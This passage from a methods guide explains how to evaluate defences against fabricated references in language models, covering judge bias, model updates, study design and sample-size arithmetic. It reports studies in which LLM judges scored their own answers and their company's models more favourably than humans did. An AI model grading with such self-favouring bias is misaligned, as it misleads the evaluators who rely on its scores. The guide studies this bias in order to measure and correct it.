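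Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested for such leniency with human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models. The same models also served as judges. The analysis fitted an equation that, slightly simplified, is

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *g* (if the answer is the judge's own) + *f* (if it is from the judge's family).

A positive *g* means that a judge scores its own answers higher than humans do, after allowing for how strict it is in general. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a positive *g*, and both favoured other models from their own company. The effect was around 0.02 on a scale where most scores lay between 0.90 and 1, which is about as large as the difference between the two models' scores. The effect was larger for logical correctness, the measure that includes factual accuracy.

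The human ratings were noisy, which can inflate the estimate of bias. Judges' scores also correlated only weakly with these ratings, with rank correlations above 0.4 on the measures where people agreed best. Judges do better on narrow questions. When checking whether a reference was right, the judge used by Fan and colleagues matched human annotators 97% of the time. Asking a judge about one claim at a time is therefore safer than asking for an overall rating.

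Newer models show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and ranked all eight answers to each. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed it. This gap ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Answer quality can't explain the gap, because every judge ranked the same answers. But the judges were compared only with other models, and the planned review by physicians was unfinished, so the results don't establish whose ranking was right.

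Not all judges favour their own answers. Llama 3 8B underrated its own in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, and *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% across judges on one benchmark. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias of the particular judge by comparing its scores with human ratings or other trusted judgments of quality, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also recommends.

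Hiding the author's name from a judge prevents bias from labels but not from writing style, which probably explains why two studies got different results. Ansari and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with names hidden (1.24 places) than with names shown (1.15). In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know the source. Their judges scored selections rather than written text, so there was no writing style to favour. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had made it.

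Evaluators can reduce the effect of style by removing the reasoning, putting all answers in one format and shuffling them before the judge sees them. This matters especially for step-by-step prompting, which makes answers longer. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.3 places higher. Longer answers may also be better, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the link with length almost vanished after they controlled for human ratings.

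A judge from another company avoids family bias, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest a panel from several companies when no human ratings are available. Neither fully solves the problem, because strong models from different companies make many of the same errors. The judge must at least be a different model from the verifier, because a model that does both jobs will tend to approve the wrong answers it already passed as a verifier. Someone should also check a random sample from every condition by hand, since a judge that is accurate overall can still be lenient towards one condition.

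### Model updates and repeated runs

A developer can change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did several times with GPT-4o. If an evaluator runs the control in March and the defence in May, an update in April would confound the comparison. Where the developer offers dated versions, the evaluator can avoid this by requesting one, as Zhang and colleagues did with the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Otherwise, the evaluator can run all conditions in the same period, in random order, and repeat part of the control at the end to see whether its score has changed.

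A model also gives different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times. For step-by-step prompting on GPT-4o-mini, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.25 points on a common-sense test to 1.5 on a programming test. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, self-consistency averaged 67.1% and a single step-by-step answer averaged 66.4%. That 0.7-point difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the runs don't show which method was better.

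Repeated runs measure only the randomness of the model. They don't show whether another set of questions would give the same result, so ten runs on 50 questions can't replace a test on 500 questions.

### A design with four conditions

The four conditions are no defence, chain-of-thought prompting alone, a verifier alone, and both together. In this example, each prompt asks for ten references on a topic. A plain list takes 500 tokens, a list with written reasoning takes 1,000, and a verifier's check of one list takes 500 (all three figures are invented). Each condition may use up to 6,000 tokens per prompt.

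| | No verifier | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 12 lists, keep the ten references that recur most | 6 lists and 6 checks, keep the ten with the highest scores |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6 lists, keep the ten that recur most | 4 lists and 4 checks, keep the ten with the highest scores |

The condition with neither defence uses its token budget to generate more lists, so a defence has to beat the best simple use of the same number of tokens. A condition with one plain list per prompt is also worth adding as a reference point, since it takes little compute. Because voting stops improving after a certain number of answers, the evaluator should ideally repeat the comparison at a smaller and a larger budget.

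All four conditions use the same dated version of the model, the same topics and the same scoring. If the verifier can search the web, the model must also be able to search while writing its lists. The conditions without reasoning need a direct prompt that actually prevents it, and any hidden reasoning counts towards the budget. The evaluator uses the true answers only for scoring. The model may leave any of the ten places in each final list blank, so that the evaluator can report blanks, valid references and invalid references separately.

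Methods given equal budgets may still be treated unequally. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, some debate transcripts grew longer than the serving software could accept, and the software gave no warning. Debate had scored 1.8 points below voting, and correcting the problem brought them level. A pilot run should confirm that no condition loses part of its input or output.

### How many references to test

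Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a fall in invalid references from 30% to 20%. If every reference were independent, the number needed in each condition would be

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The constant 7.85 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. Here *n* is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290.

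References from the same answer are not independent, because errors tend to cluster. Statisticians describe this with a within-answer correlation ρ, which is 0 if the references are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With *m* references per answer, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

For ten references per prompt and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the evaluator needs about 812 references per condition, or 82 prompts. The number of prompts needed ranges from 29 if ρ is 0 to 290 if ρ is 1.

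A correlation (ρ) of 0.2 is plausible. In the orthopaedic test of GPT-5 by Bernstein and colleagues, the share of reference lists without errors is consistent with a correlation of roughly 0.25, assuming eight references per list. Correlation at this level greatly reduces the information in a small study. Linardon and colleagues collected 176 GPT-4o references, but from only six literature reviews. With a ρ of 0.2, those 176 references carry about as much information as 26 independent ones.

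A study needs fewer prompts if every condition uses the same ones, because a difficult topic then affects all the conditions. If a prompt's error rates in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 41 prompts would be enough instead of 82. A pilot study can estimate both correlations.

The analysis also has to account for the grouping of references by prompt. One simple method is the clustered bootstrap. Software draws 82 prompts at random from the 82, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each prompt's references in every condition. It recalculates the difference between conditions, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Ferreira and colleagues used this method to resample whole teams of models.

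An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it needs a larger test. Imagine that 30% of references are invalid with neither defence, 20% with either one alone and 15% with both. The verifier removes 10 points without step-by-step reasoning and 5 points with it, which makes the interaction 5 points. Its uncertainty combines the errors of four measured rates instead of two, and the effect is half as large. The calculation becomes

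*n* = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05²,

or about 2,060 independent references per condition. With the same clustering, this is about 580 prompts, seven times as many as before.

Whether the two defences interact also depends on the scale. If both together gave an error rate of 13.3%, the verifier would remove a third of the errors with or without reasoning, so there would be no interaction in relative terms. There would still be an interaction in percentage points, because the verifier would remove 10 points without reasoning and 6.7 with it. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

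Someone deciding what to install may only need to know whether using both defences together beats using the better one alone (here, 15% against 20%), not how large the interaction between them is. Detecting that difference takes about 253 prompts. Four conditions give six possible pairs to compare, so the evaluator should also name the main comparison in advance.

### Questions to ask about a published claim

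- How many valid and invalid references or answers did the system give with and without the defence, and how often did it decline?
- Did the control condition really prevent written reasoning?
- How many tokens did each condition use, including checks and hidden reasoning, and what did self-consistency or a better model achieve for the same cost?
- Did every condition have the same information, and did the method work without the true answers?
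- Could the model have memorised the test questions?
- Who or what judged the answers, and how often did people agree with the judge in each condition?
- Which dated version of the model did the evaluators test, and how many times did they run it?
- How many separate prompts did they use, and does the margin of error allow for several references from one answer?
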